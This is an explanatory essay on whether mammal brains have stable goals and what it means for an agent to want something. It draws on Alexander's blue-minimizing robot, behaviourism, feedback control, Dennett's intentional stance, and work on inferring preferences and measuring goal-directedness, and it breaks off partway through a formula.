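# Whether mammal brains have stable goals, and what it means for an agent to want something

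## The objection that brains run but do not want

People often explain what other people and animals do by what they want. They say, for example, that a dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out. Economists similarly treat a person's choices as expressing preferences, which rank some options above others. Some writers object that mammal brains, including human brains, have no consistent preferences, just as many algorithms have none. On their view, a brain runs its procedures, and any direction in its behaviour comes from what built it, trained it or surrounds it. Whether they are right depends on what brains do, which psychologists and neuroscientists can study, but also on what it means to want something, which experiments alone can't settle.

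### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, illustrated the objection with a simple robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay for the online forum LessWrong. The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret, and its whole program is a single loop. On each pass, it moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera round and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the scene where the blue appeared, and carries on.

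Alexander's robot is programmed to shoot whatever registers as blue. Anyone watching it would say that it destroys blue things, and probably that it aims to rid the world of them, but its behaviour doesn't fit that aim. When Alexander puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it fires through the image on every visit and ignores the projector, which a machine that aimed at less blue would shoot. It still fires at the image after Alexander adds a side module with human-level intelligence and supposes that someone teaches the module exactly how holograms work. The robot also does nothing to stop anyone fitting a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow objects register as blue. Once the lens is on, the robot shoots yellow objects and makes no attempt to correct for the change.

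A defender could revise the description to say that the robot minimises whatever its present camera registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting, the statistical term for fitting known data so closely that predictions of new data suffer. Readers commenting on the essay proposed instead that the robot ranks "see blue and shoot" above "see blue and hold fire", but they noted that a blue-tinted mirror would lead it to fire at itself and wreck its own gun. They then proposed that it ranks "see blue and try to shoot" higher, but it would just as readily fire a shot that destroyed the program that does the trying. One reader was then inclined to concede that goals could not describe the behaviour at all.

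Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out a procedure without aiming at an outcome. If anyone had the goal, it was the builder. He imagines that the builder was the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to hit terrorists in blue uniforms. Programmers turned that purpose into code, and the code no longer contained it.

The robot is imaginary, and Alexander can stipulate everything inside it, so it is not evidence about mammals. The case does show that behaviour can look well aimed in familiar surroundings even when the agent has no aim, and that unusual surroundings can expose this. The parallel with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the robot's module that understands holograms has no control over the laser. A commenter compared the robot to someone whose brain lesion has cut verbal reasoning off from control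 of the body. That comparison may be fair, but it makes the robot a doubtful model of a person without such an injury.

### Wants, goals, preferences and policies

Suppose Ruth catches the 7.40 train to work each morning. Being on that train is her *goal* if her behaviour works to bring it about. For example, she walks faster when she is late, and takes the canal path when roadworks close the street. A *want*, or desire, is a state we attribute to Ruth to explain why she pursues that goal. The dispute is about what that state consists of.

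A *preference* ranks one option above another. Ruth prefers the 7.40 train to the 8.10, and the 8.10 to driving. Her preferences are *consistent* if they all fit into one ranking. They would not fit if she also chose driving over the 7.40, because her preferences would then form a circle, or if her choice between the trains flipped when the railway renamed them. A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she ranks higher, such as 3 for the 7.40, 2 for the 8.10 and 1 for the car. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 50, 2 and 1 would work as well.

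A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. Ruth's mornings could be described by a list of such rules: leave at 7.20, take the canal path if the street is closed, and drive if it snows. The list need not mention any outcome. Someone who followed it blindly would act just like Ruth on most mornings. But if the railway moved the train to 7.30, Ruth would leave earlier once she heard, while the list-follower would still leave at 7.20 and miss it. Alexander's robot also follows a list blindly, and its list is very short.

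### The argument in five steps

Stated in these terms, the objection about brains runs as follows.

1. To want something is to have a consistent, stable ranking of outcomes that one's behaviour serves.
2. The choices of mammals do not fit such a ranking.
3. The procedures that the brain runs explain those choices.
4. What shaped the procedures, together with the surroundings, explains why the choices look directed.
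5. So the brain wants nothing.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone, provided that behaviour cannot serve a ranking that the choices do not fit. Steps 3 and 4 answer the protest that the dog at the door is plainly after something. If the dog has no wants, something else must explain why it keeps scratching, and these steps explain it by procedures and their history.

Step 1 is a claim about meaning, and people argue over it by asking what they would count as wanting. The other premises are largely empirical. Each premise could be false even if the others are true.

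A man can want a cigarette and also want to be free of cigarettes. If both of those are wants, then the objection is wrong that wanting requires a single ranking, and inconsistent choices do not show whether he wants things. The claim that choices follow no stable ranking is also open to doubt. The reversals that experimenters find might be slips around a fairly steady ranking, or they might occur mainly in the unusual choices that experimenters set.

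Brains could run procedures and still have goals. Alexander grants in *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011) that an AI built to maximise utility would have goals, and that those goals would be lines in its program. So running a procedure does not show that something lacks goals; that depends on whether any part of the procedure functions as a goal. Alexander objects that no line of the robot's code looks remotely like a goal, though one reader disputed even that, since the code tests the blue value against a threshold. Both of them could read the robot's program, but nobody has a comparable program listing for a dog.

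Explaining how a state was shaped does not show that the state is missing. A sailor can steer by a chart even though someone else drew it and determined what it looks like. Step 4 depends on the stronger claim that a present want explains nothing beyond what the history and surroundings already explain.

### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" in step 1 covers four properties. A preference is stable across descriptions if rewording the options doesn't change it. Tom, who is on a diet, lacks this stability if he takes a yoghurt labelled 90 per cent fat-free but refuses the same yoghurt labelled 10 per cent fat. A preference is stable across situations if it holds from one setting to another, and stable over time if it holds from one month or year to the next. It is stable under reflection if Tom still has it after comparing all his choices side by side and thinking them over.

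Suppose Tom refuses cake at the office every weekday for ten years and eats it every Sunday at his mother's. His ranking of cake doesn't depend on how it is labelled or change over the years, but it does depend on the setting. If he instead dropped the diet everywhere in March, his preference would change over time but could still be the same in every setting. If he ate biscuits every night for years, at home and on holiday, while wishing he didn't, he would have every kind of stability except the reflective kind.

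Whether Tom has a stable ranking depends largely on how finely one describes his options. If the Sunday option is really "cake with my mother", he may have one unvarying ranking in which her company tips the balance. The same reply applies to an example in *Secrets of the eliminati*. People run from burning buildings, yet most do not sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival. Alexander infers that they have a set of separate behaviours and no single attitude to death that drives them all. A commenter answered that several preferences may be at work. In a fire the wish to live acts more or less alone, whereas with cryonics it competes with wishes to conform and to put things off. Both accounts fit the two facts, but a theorist who may add preferences freely can fit any behaviour, so the commenter's account is again open to Alexander's charge of overfitting.

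Alexander distinguishes two of the four kinds in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a later essay in the same series. He imagines a man, Bob, who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000 and five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. Bob gives the same answers after forgetting his first ones, so they are stable over time. But if he sees both answers together, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change them. An equation could describe Bob's original sentencing, with terms for the thief's wealth, Bob's hunger and how well his local sports team is doing. Alexander is reluctant to call this equation a preference because Bob would be horrified by it.

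Alexander addressed which kinds of stability wanting requires when a commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* pressed him with a looser definition of a goal, taken from the theory of control systems such as thermostats. He replied that a real goal holds whatever the context, so a robot that truly had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars. But he accepted that his own robot did have goals on the looser definition, and he restated his thesis to say that those goals were "not context-independent and reflective". This is a much weaker claim than that the robot has no goals. Tom, with his biscuits and his Sundays, may lack the same two kinds of stability, and few people would conclude that he wants nothing.

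### Who has pressed the objection, and how far

Behaviourists attacked talk of goals long before anyone used it in an argument about consistency. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, said psychology should predict and control behaviour, and recognised no dividing line between humans and other animals. This is a rule about method, so a psychologist could follow it and still believe that rats want things.

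B. F. Skinner went further in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). He held that a man acts because of the consequences that followed similar acts in the past, never because of consequences still to come. His pigeon learns to peck a spot on a wall for food. When Skinner removes the spot, the bird keeps returning to the place and cocking its eye at it. In his account, the earlier rewards explain this behavior, even if one describes it as looking for the spot. He treats a man hunting for his glasses the same way, writing that there is "no current goal" to take into account. If the man says he is looking for his glasses, Skinner takes this to mean that he has lost them, or that he will stop when he finds them.

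The translation works better for the pigeon than for the man. Someone who keeps opening drawers until he finds his glasses, and then stops, is organising his behaviour around an outcome, which comes close to having a goal in the sense given above. Skinner's case also supports only step 4 of the five-step argument. It doesn't depend on inconsistency, since he would explain a rat with perfectly orderly choices in the same way. And according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he excluded inner physiological processes from psychology along with inward experience, so his view fits poorly with a claim about procedures in the brain.

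Other behaviourists would reject the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes analytical behaviourism, one of several logically distinct behaviourist claims, as a claim about what mental words mean. In its account, the idea of a mental state is the idea of a tendency to behave in certain ways. On this view, a dog that reliably scratches at doors and runs out when they open wants to go out, and no discovery about its brain could show otherwise.

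Luke Muehlhauser raised a narrower doubt on LessWrong in August 2011. He asked in what sense humans can want states of the world, given that their choices shift with the wording of the options, and he left the question open. A reader of Alexander's robot essay extended the point to software, remarking that a tax program has no general goal of completing tax forms and so will not take over the world to complete more of them. The reader was unsure about humans and proposed testing whether a supposed goal still implies definite behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the mildest related argument. It accepts that people have preferences and denies only that theorists should treat them as basic.

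Alexander made the strongest claim of the group and then qualified it. "I don't think there are true preferences," he wrote in *Secrets of the eliminati*. If he eats dinner at six every day, one may say that he prefers to eat at six, but in his view the preference only summarizes the behaviour and does not cause it. He then used reflective equilibrium to allow for something close to a preference. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, starts from considered judgments about cases and looks for general principles that accommodate them. Alexander concluded that a tendency that survives such a process is about as near to a preference as anyone will get. By that standard, Bob can have preferences once he has compared his two sentences and corrected them. A mouse presumably cannot compare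 its own tendencies and revise them, so it would have none.

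## Goal-directed behaviour in simple systems

A mouse keeps its body near 37°C both in a warm nest and on a cold floor. In one sense that makes 37°C a goal, even if the mouse has no preferences by Alexander's standard. Alexander allowed that his robot had goals in this looser sense, which doesn't require a mind.

### Negative feedback

In a classic account, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition, such as contact with a target. A torpedo that homes on a ship fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way towards no final condition. The torpedo is steered by the gap between it and its target, and the paper called this control by the margin of error negative feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper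 grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device for predicting the paths of enemy aircraft.

A household thermostat works in the same way. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, describes a simple one made from two thin strips of different metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts, so the pair bends as the temperature changes.

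1. The house loses heat, and the strip bends as it cools.
2. At 70°F the bent strip trips a switch, and the heater comes on.
3. The heater warms the air around the strip.
4. The strip bends back and releases the switch, and the heater stops.

On a hot day the thermostat's metal strip bends the other way and starts the air conditioning at 74°F. The feedback is negative because the heater removes the condition that turned it on. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, the heater would come on in a hot house and make it hotter.

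The feedback loop does not depend on future events. The thermostat's strip responds to the present temperature, and the torpedo responds to signals reaching it from the ship. Skinner refused to explain acts by their future consequences, and feedback explains how behaviour can home in on an outcome without appealing to them.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback can fail. A light-seeking machine that overshoots a moving lamp may swing back too hard, overshoot further on the other side, and miss altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, a claim physiologists could test.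 They said at one point that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback, but they also classed a snake's strike as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for the snake to correct on the way.

### Persistence and plasticity

Another way to identify goals is to look only at the paths things take, not at their machinery. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, credit the two criteria for this approach, persistence and plasticity, to Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* is returning to a path towards an end after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is finding such a path from many different starting points. A bacterium swimming towards food has both, as McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. The water keeps pushing it off course, but on average it moves towards higher concentrations of food,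 wherever it enters the gradient. A thrown ball has no persistence, since it doesn't return to its old path after a gust of wind.

A marble in a bowl meets both criteria. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back.

It is harder to judge whether a river is goal-directed, because the answer depends on which goal one names. A river does well if the goal is lower ground, since its water gets there from many springs and flows round a rockfall or rises until it spills over. But some rivers fail if the goal is the sea. The Bear River in the western United States, for example, ends in the Great Salt Lake, more than a kilometre above sea level.

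A working thermostat easily passes the test of persistence, since it corrects changes in the house's temperature. *The Road to Wanting* describes one whose thermometer sticks at 67°F, so it no longer corrects anything and the heater keeps running however hot the house becomes. Even a working thermostat would fail in a blizzard too severe for the heater. Persistence therefore holds only over some range of disturbances, and anyone who says a system has a goal in this sense should be able to say what that range is.

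Alexander's robot passes the test for goal-directed behaviour within a narrow range of conditions. It fires again if a shot misses and the target is still in view on the next sweep, and it stops once the target is gone. The hologram breaks this loop much as the stuck thermometer does, because firing doesn't change what the camera registers. The colour-inverting lens is more like a lamp placed beside a thermostat, which keeps the metal strip warm while the house freezes. In both cases the device responds to its own reading as before but no longer produces the outcome its owner wanted.

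### The digger wasp

For decades, writers on the mind have used the digger wasp *Sphex* as their standard example of behaviour that only looks purposeful. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and leaves it at the mouth of her burrow. She goes in alone, comes out, and drags the cricket inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never varied her routine.

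*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this came to be treated as a general fact about wasps. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in a 1963 book without naming Fabre, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spread Wooldridge's version. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

Fabre's own results were mixed, and so were those of later tests. All the wasps he tested in the first colony were as inflexible as the famous one. In a second colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. Wasps in another locality repeated the visit every time. In a 1985 study of 31 wasps of a related species, Jane Brockmann moved each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen different spots. Keijzer reports that twelve repeated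 the visit every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought even the repetition was useful, since prey pulled in backwards can easily get stuck.

The forty repetitions are also a good example of persistence. Each time Fabre moved the cricket, the wasp brought it back to the entrance, and he stopped before she did. If her goal was to have the cricket at the entrance, she pursued it every time. She failed only to get it into the burrow, and only under a disturbance that her routine could not handle.

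The wasps that changed their routine overcame that disturbance as well. If Anyone Builds It says they behaved as though they could learn from a failed policy, but concedes that they may have followed a slightly higher-level rule for skipping steps. The same doubt applies to any flexible behaviour, because a longer list of rules could in principle produce it.

### Can the marble be excluded?

Few people would say that a marble has a goal, so persistence and plasticity seem too broad as criteria for having one. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only in active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. This excludes marbles and rivers, which are passive, but leaves open what an active system must do with its energy to count as having a goal.

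William Powers, who developed control theory as a psychology, gave a fuller answer. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that control systems control what they sense, and that their output varies in whatever way this takes. He uses one equation for how a system's output depends on its input, and another for how the input depends on the output and on outside disturbances. A heater makes a simple example. Let *T* be the indoor temperature that the heater senses, *r* the reference temperature it compares *T* with, *D* the outdoor temperature, and *k* the strength of the heater's response. The heater adds *k*(*r* − *T*) degrees, so

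*T* = *D* + *k*(*r* − *T*), which gives *T* = (*D* + *kr*) / (1 + *k*).

If *r* is 20°C and *k* is 19, the house is 19°C inside when it is 0°C outside. If the outdoor temperature then falls to −10°C, the house cools by only half a degree, to 18.5°C, because the heater now adds 28.5 degrees instead of 19.

The user of a heater sets *r* with a dial. Powers says that internal processes set the corresponding reference signal in an organism, and he identifies purpose with that signal. Observers can't see it directly, so they have to infer it from the state the input keeps returning to, and they can easily get it wrong. For example, a helmsman may keep the compass reading several degrees off the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north there. An observer who assumed that he meant to match the reading to the course would record a steady error.

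This excludes the marble and the river, since neither compares a sensed quantity with a reference. It also explains the case of the lamp beside the thermostat, because the thermostat controls the temperature of its own strip and affects the house only by doing so. But it separates organisms from appliances less well. If an engineer added a timer that lowered the thermostat's setting at night, a process inside the device would set the reference. Few people would think the timer had given the thermostat a purpose of its own.

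McShea and Babcock prefer to count the marble as goal-directed. In their field theory, a goal-directed system consists of a smaller thing inside a larger field that directs it. The field is present wherever the smaller thing strays, so it can always guide that thing back. They cite an experiment in which researchers fitted dung beetles with shields that hid the night sky. Beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled their dung straight away from the pile, while the shielded ones lost their bearings. Gravity similarly guides the marble, which they consider goal-directed to a very small degree. The degree rises with the number of nested levels and the number of different parts, so a beetle, which has many such systems, ranks far above a marble.

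Babcock and McShea expect the objection that almost anything could count as a field, and they reply that almost anything can count as a mechanism too. The reply is partly fair, but nobody uses the concept of a mechanism to decide which things have goals.

A more serious difficulty is that a field often doesn't determine which goal a creature has. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beaches where they were born. Two turtles from different beaches can swim in the same stretch of sea, under the same field, and head for different places. Each can use the field to tell where it is, but the difference in where they go must come from something in the turtles. So step 4 of the objection, which traces direction to an agent's history and surroundings, gets less support from the theory than it might seem to.

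In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea placed wants inside the agent, proposing that a want is probably a neural field containing the mechanism that generates behaviour. On this account, a man's desire to post a letter persists while a neighbour stops him for a chat, and then directs him back towards the post office. McShea and Babcock call the proposal speculative and say that neurobiology neither contradicts nor supports it. The proposal can't yet be used to find out which animals have wants.

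The neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis asked whether there is a unified system that could have a goal, regardless of how it behaves. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses simulated creatures that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each creature's network had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, and thirteen produced creatures that never made a mistake.

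Albantakis compares two of the networks that performed perfectly. In one, signals run only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. She applies integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. It measures how much a system's parts constrain one another using Φ, which is roughly the information lost when one divides the system at its weakest point. The forward-only network has a Φ of zero, so she regards it as a set of switches that an observer has grouped together. In the other network, the two hidden elements have a Φ above zero, and she counts that pair, without the sensors and motors, as causally autonomous.

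If she is right, watching a creature's behaviour can't show whether it has goals of its own, since both of her creatures did the task perfectly. But the comparison doesn't show that the integrated one has any. A creature needs only two elements that affect each other to count as integrated, and she says that such creatures are still a long way from intrinsic goals. The result also depends on integrated information theory. Someone who rejects the theory has little reason to see more than a difference in wiring. The wiring also mattered little to success on this task, as only six of the thirteen perfect strains had evolved feedback connections. In a harder version of the task, the networks did become more integrated.

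### What mammals regulate

Mammals have goals by any test based on feedback. People shiver when they are cold and sweat when they overheat. After a meal the pancreas releases insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and when blood sugar falls too far it releases glucagon, which raises it again. The kidneys retain more salt when the body is short of it and excrete more when there is too much. The target levels for temperature, blood sugar and salt are fairly stable across situations and over years, so mammals have stable goals in this weak sense.

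Wanting something seems to take more than regulating it. A man under general anaesthetic still regulates his blood sugar, but nobody would say he wants it at a certain level. *The Road to Wanting* says a thermostat doesn't predict what its actions will do or search for alternatives, and his pancreas doesn't either. Suppose a diabetic woman has taken too much insulin and her blood sugar is dropping. Her body can release stored sugar, but it has only a few fixed responses like this. She can go to the kitchen for juice and, if the carton is empty, look for honey instead, because she expects it to raise her blood sugar too.

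The body can also keep regulating itself against a person's wishes. A hunger striker's liver keeps releasing sugar into his blood while he refuses the food that would replace it. Bodies even have something like priorities among their targets. A badly dehydrated man sweats less, which saves water but lets his temperature rise. If a fixed order of priority among bodily targets were enough for wanting, his reduced sweating would be some evidence that he wanted water more than coolness, even if he were unconscious. Step 1 of the objection therefore needs a further condition for wanting besides a stable ranking that behaviour serves, whether or not it is right to require such a ranking.

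## Wanting as a description given by an observer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. For example, to predict whether a hunger striker will accept a bowl of soup tomorrow, a doctor needs to know what he is striking for. She can predict what his liver will do from his hormone levels, and would gain nothing by crediting the liver with wants. The definition depends on an observer's success in explaining and predicting behaviour, and does not specify what is inside the system.

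### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Suppose Nadia is playing against one and leaves her queen where its bishop can safely take it. She could predict the reply from the *physical stance*, by applying the laws of nature to the state of the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. From the *design stance*, she would assume that the machine works as its makers designed it, and follow the instructions in its program. From the *intentional stance*, she would treat it as having information about the board and the goal of winning, work out its best move, and expect it to take her queen.

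The stances fail in different circumstances. If someone has spilled water into the computer, Nadia needs the physical stance to predict what it will do. If the programmer made a mistake about bishops, she can predict the resulting blunder from the design stance, but from the intentional stance she would expect a good move. Dennett still thought the intentional stance was a player's best hope against the strongest programs of 1971, which were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairman can each use a different one without contradicting each other.

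People take the intentional stance towards animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, almost anyone will predict that it goes for the cheese, even without knowing how it was trained. When such a prediction about a person fails, observers first suppose that he lacked some information or cared more about something else, and only later doubt his rationality. This makes the stance hard to refute, and Alexander's charge of overfitting would apply to an observer who kept revising the person's supposed beliefs and desires without limit.

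Alexander's robot does poorly on this test. An observer using the design stance can predict its every shot, but one who assumed it wanted less blue in the world would wrongly predict how it responds to the hologram. A dog's owner has no program to consult, and no other method works as well for him as asking what the dog wants.

### Real patterns

A description can be useful without being true. In 1971 Dennett said only that one can predict intentional systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he set aside whether they really have any. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called mild realism, which he placed between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs.

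Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A lorry's centre of gravity is a mathematical point and not one of its parts, but an engineer can use it to work out whether the lorry will tip over on a bend. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thought that scientists rightly take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces, and that beliefs could deserve to be taken seriously for a similar reason.

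Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending one dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, a single short sentence describes the whole picture. If a printer has flipped some of the dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions. With enough exceptions, the sentence and the list together are no shorter than the dot-by-dot version.

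Suppose Asha films her dog for a month. A record of every movement would fill many volumes. The sentence "He wants to go out whenever he hears the lead, except when he is ill" summarises a good part of that record in one line, and it also predicts what he will do next month. Her neighbour may never notice this pattern, just as some people can't see the bars in a noisy picture. Asha's interests and senses affect what she notices, but not whether a given summary shortens the record.

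This test is easy to pass. "It rolls to the bottom" shortens the record of a marble in a bowl, but we need not conclude that the marble wants to be there. Anyone who claims that something has wants must therefore show that describing it in terms of beliefs and desires shortens the record more than other descriptions would. Such terms add nothing to the law of gravity for the marble, but they very probably help a lot for the dog. Dennett bases his claim about cases like the dog on the success of everyday prediction, not on a calculation. He said he aimed only to show that his view of mental states was quite possibly right.

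### Limits on what an interpreter may say

An observer who knows only what someone does can explain it with different combinations of beliefs and desires. If Leila takes an umbrella out on a clear morning, she may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect fierce sun and want shade. Dennett accepted that beliefs and desires depend on each other in this way, but thought that three things constrain them: what a creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

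Other philosophers put stricter limits on the interpreter. Donald Davidson described radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts out knowing neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs. He argued that the interpreter must follow a principle of charity and read the speaker as largely consistent and right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought the interpreter had no choice about this, because if Leila were wrong about nearly everything to do with umbrellas, nothing would make her beliefs about umbrellas rather than about something else.

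David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man he called Karl settle what Karl believes and wants. He required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. He also required that they be roughly what someone with Karl's evidence and upbringing ought to have. The second requirement matters because bizarre beliefs and desires can also give good reasons for ordinary behaviour.

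These approaches have different implications for mammals. Davidson held that a creature needs a language to have thoughts, so by his standard Asha's dog wants nothing, however well she predicts his behavior. Lewis's two requirements don't mention language, and they could apply to a dog if one can say what a dog with its history ought to want.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Without limits of this kind, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation then gets the highest possible value every time. On this account, Alexander's robot perfectly maximises firing at whatever registers as blue, and a man whose choices go round in a circle also maximises something.

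Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that a rock could count as having the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They also recall an old result about inferring goals from behaviour. If an agent values every outcome at zero, nothing it does is a mistake, so this assignment of values fits any behaviour.

This would refute step 2 of the objection, which claims that mammals' choices fit no consistent ranking, but the refutation would be worthless. A ranking built by the recipe can't predict a new choice, because nobody can fill in the values for a situation until the agent has acted in it. It is also no shorter than the record it restates, so by Dennett's test it doesn't identify a pattern. People who say that a dog wants to go out mean more than that its choices fit such a ranking, but it is hard to say what else they mean.

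### The man who eats cake

Simplicity looks like the obvious way to tell real goals from invented ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do the job. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation, and here it means what the person values, not a signal in the brain. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, π, and contains all of the person's rationality and all of his biases. So

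*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer can at best learn π. Whatever reward function one picks, some planner turns it into that same policy.

Suppose Viktor eats cake whenever he can. He may be rational and like cake. He may hate cake and have a perverse planner that always picks whatever he values least. Or he may value nothing and have a planner that makes him eat cake whatever his reward function is. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, and neither would offering him money to leave the cake alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows his whole policy, including how he would respond to the money, and all three explanations still fit.

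They measure how simple a reading is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

1. Every reading that fits gives back the policy through one short operation, applying *p* to *R*. So no reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into the reading on which Viktor has no goal. They set every reward to zero and tell the planner to output the policy regardless. So this reading is about as short as any can be.
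3. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back turns a man who likes cake into one who hates it. That takes very little code, so these two readings are about equally short.

So for Viktor, simplicity gives a tie at best. Armstrong and Mindermann think that for real people it favours the wrong reading, because a sensible account of a person has to list their errors and the size of each. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about real people is a conjecture. They prove the result about the reading without a goal, but the proof assumes a programming language that can express the operations briefly, and someone could contrive a language that favours any reading.

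The tie supports the objection about brains less than it seems to. The shortest program for Viktor's policy might list the actions open to him, work out which one leads to cake, and output that action. The reading without a goal puts this program inside a planner that ignores all rewards, but the program still searches for cake. Simplicity therefore can't settle which part of the program to call the "goal", but it can still favour a program that searches for cake over a long list of separate habits, which is all Dennett requires for a real pattern.

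He could also deny that the perverse reading is a real alternative to the ordinary one. If "Viktor hates cake and always does what he hates most" gives the same predictions as the ordinary description in every possible situation, including what he says about cake, then "hates" in the first description means what "likes" means in the second. Philosophers who think that a want must be a particular state inside the agent would disagree, because they think there is a further fact about which state Viktor is in.

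### Adding assumptions about rationality

The natural reply is to assume that Viktor is more or less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend something like this. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and a preference for simple explanations. Davidson's principle of charity and Lewis's requirements are assumptions of this sort.

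Dennett justified attributing wants to animals by appealing to natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that act appropriately in their surroundings. But natural selection works on what animals do. An animal that hated food and always did what it hated most would eat just as well as one that liked food and did what it liked, and would leave as many offspring. So selection supports the claim that animals act in ways that meet their needs, but it doesn't show which of these two descriptions of their actions is right.

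An observer also has to specify how rational Viktor is. Computer scientists often assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose what they value more and otherwise make random mistakes. This assumption excludes the perverse reading, but Armstrong and Mindermann report that it fails when people repeat the same mistake, as they often do. Suppose Viktor is trying to lose weight, and he eats cake left on the counter but never cake in the cupboard. An observer who allows only random mistakes can predict every slice he eats, but will conclude that he values cake on counters. An observer who thinks that the sight of food overcomes people can also predict every slice, but will count each one as a lapse.

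People also disagree about what counts as a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the added assumptions rule out the absurd readings, but they don't settle the ordinary dispute over whether Viktor wants the cake or is too weak to resist it.

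Looking inside the agent might help show what it wants. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds given by the cards, or she may want Bob, believe his confidence, and hope to flatter him by losing. We can write each Alice as a short program. The first calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and the second calculates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the program could tell which Alice it was, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that, but a brain has no such labels.

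### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. For an agent that makes one choice among *n* options, the score is

MEG = max over *β* of E[log *q*(*d* | *s*)] − log(1/*n*),

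where *q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*βU*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*d′*, *s*)), and the sum runs over all the options *d′*.

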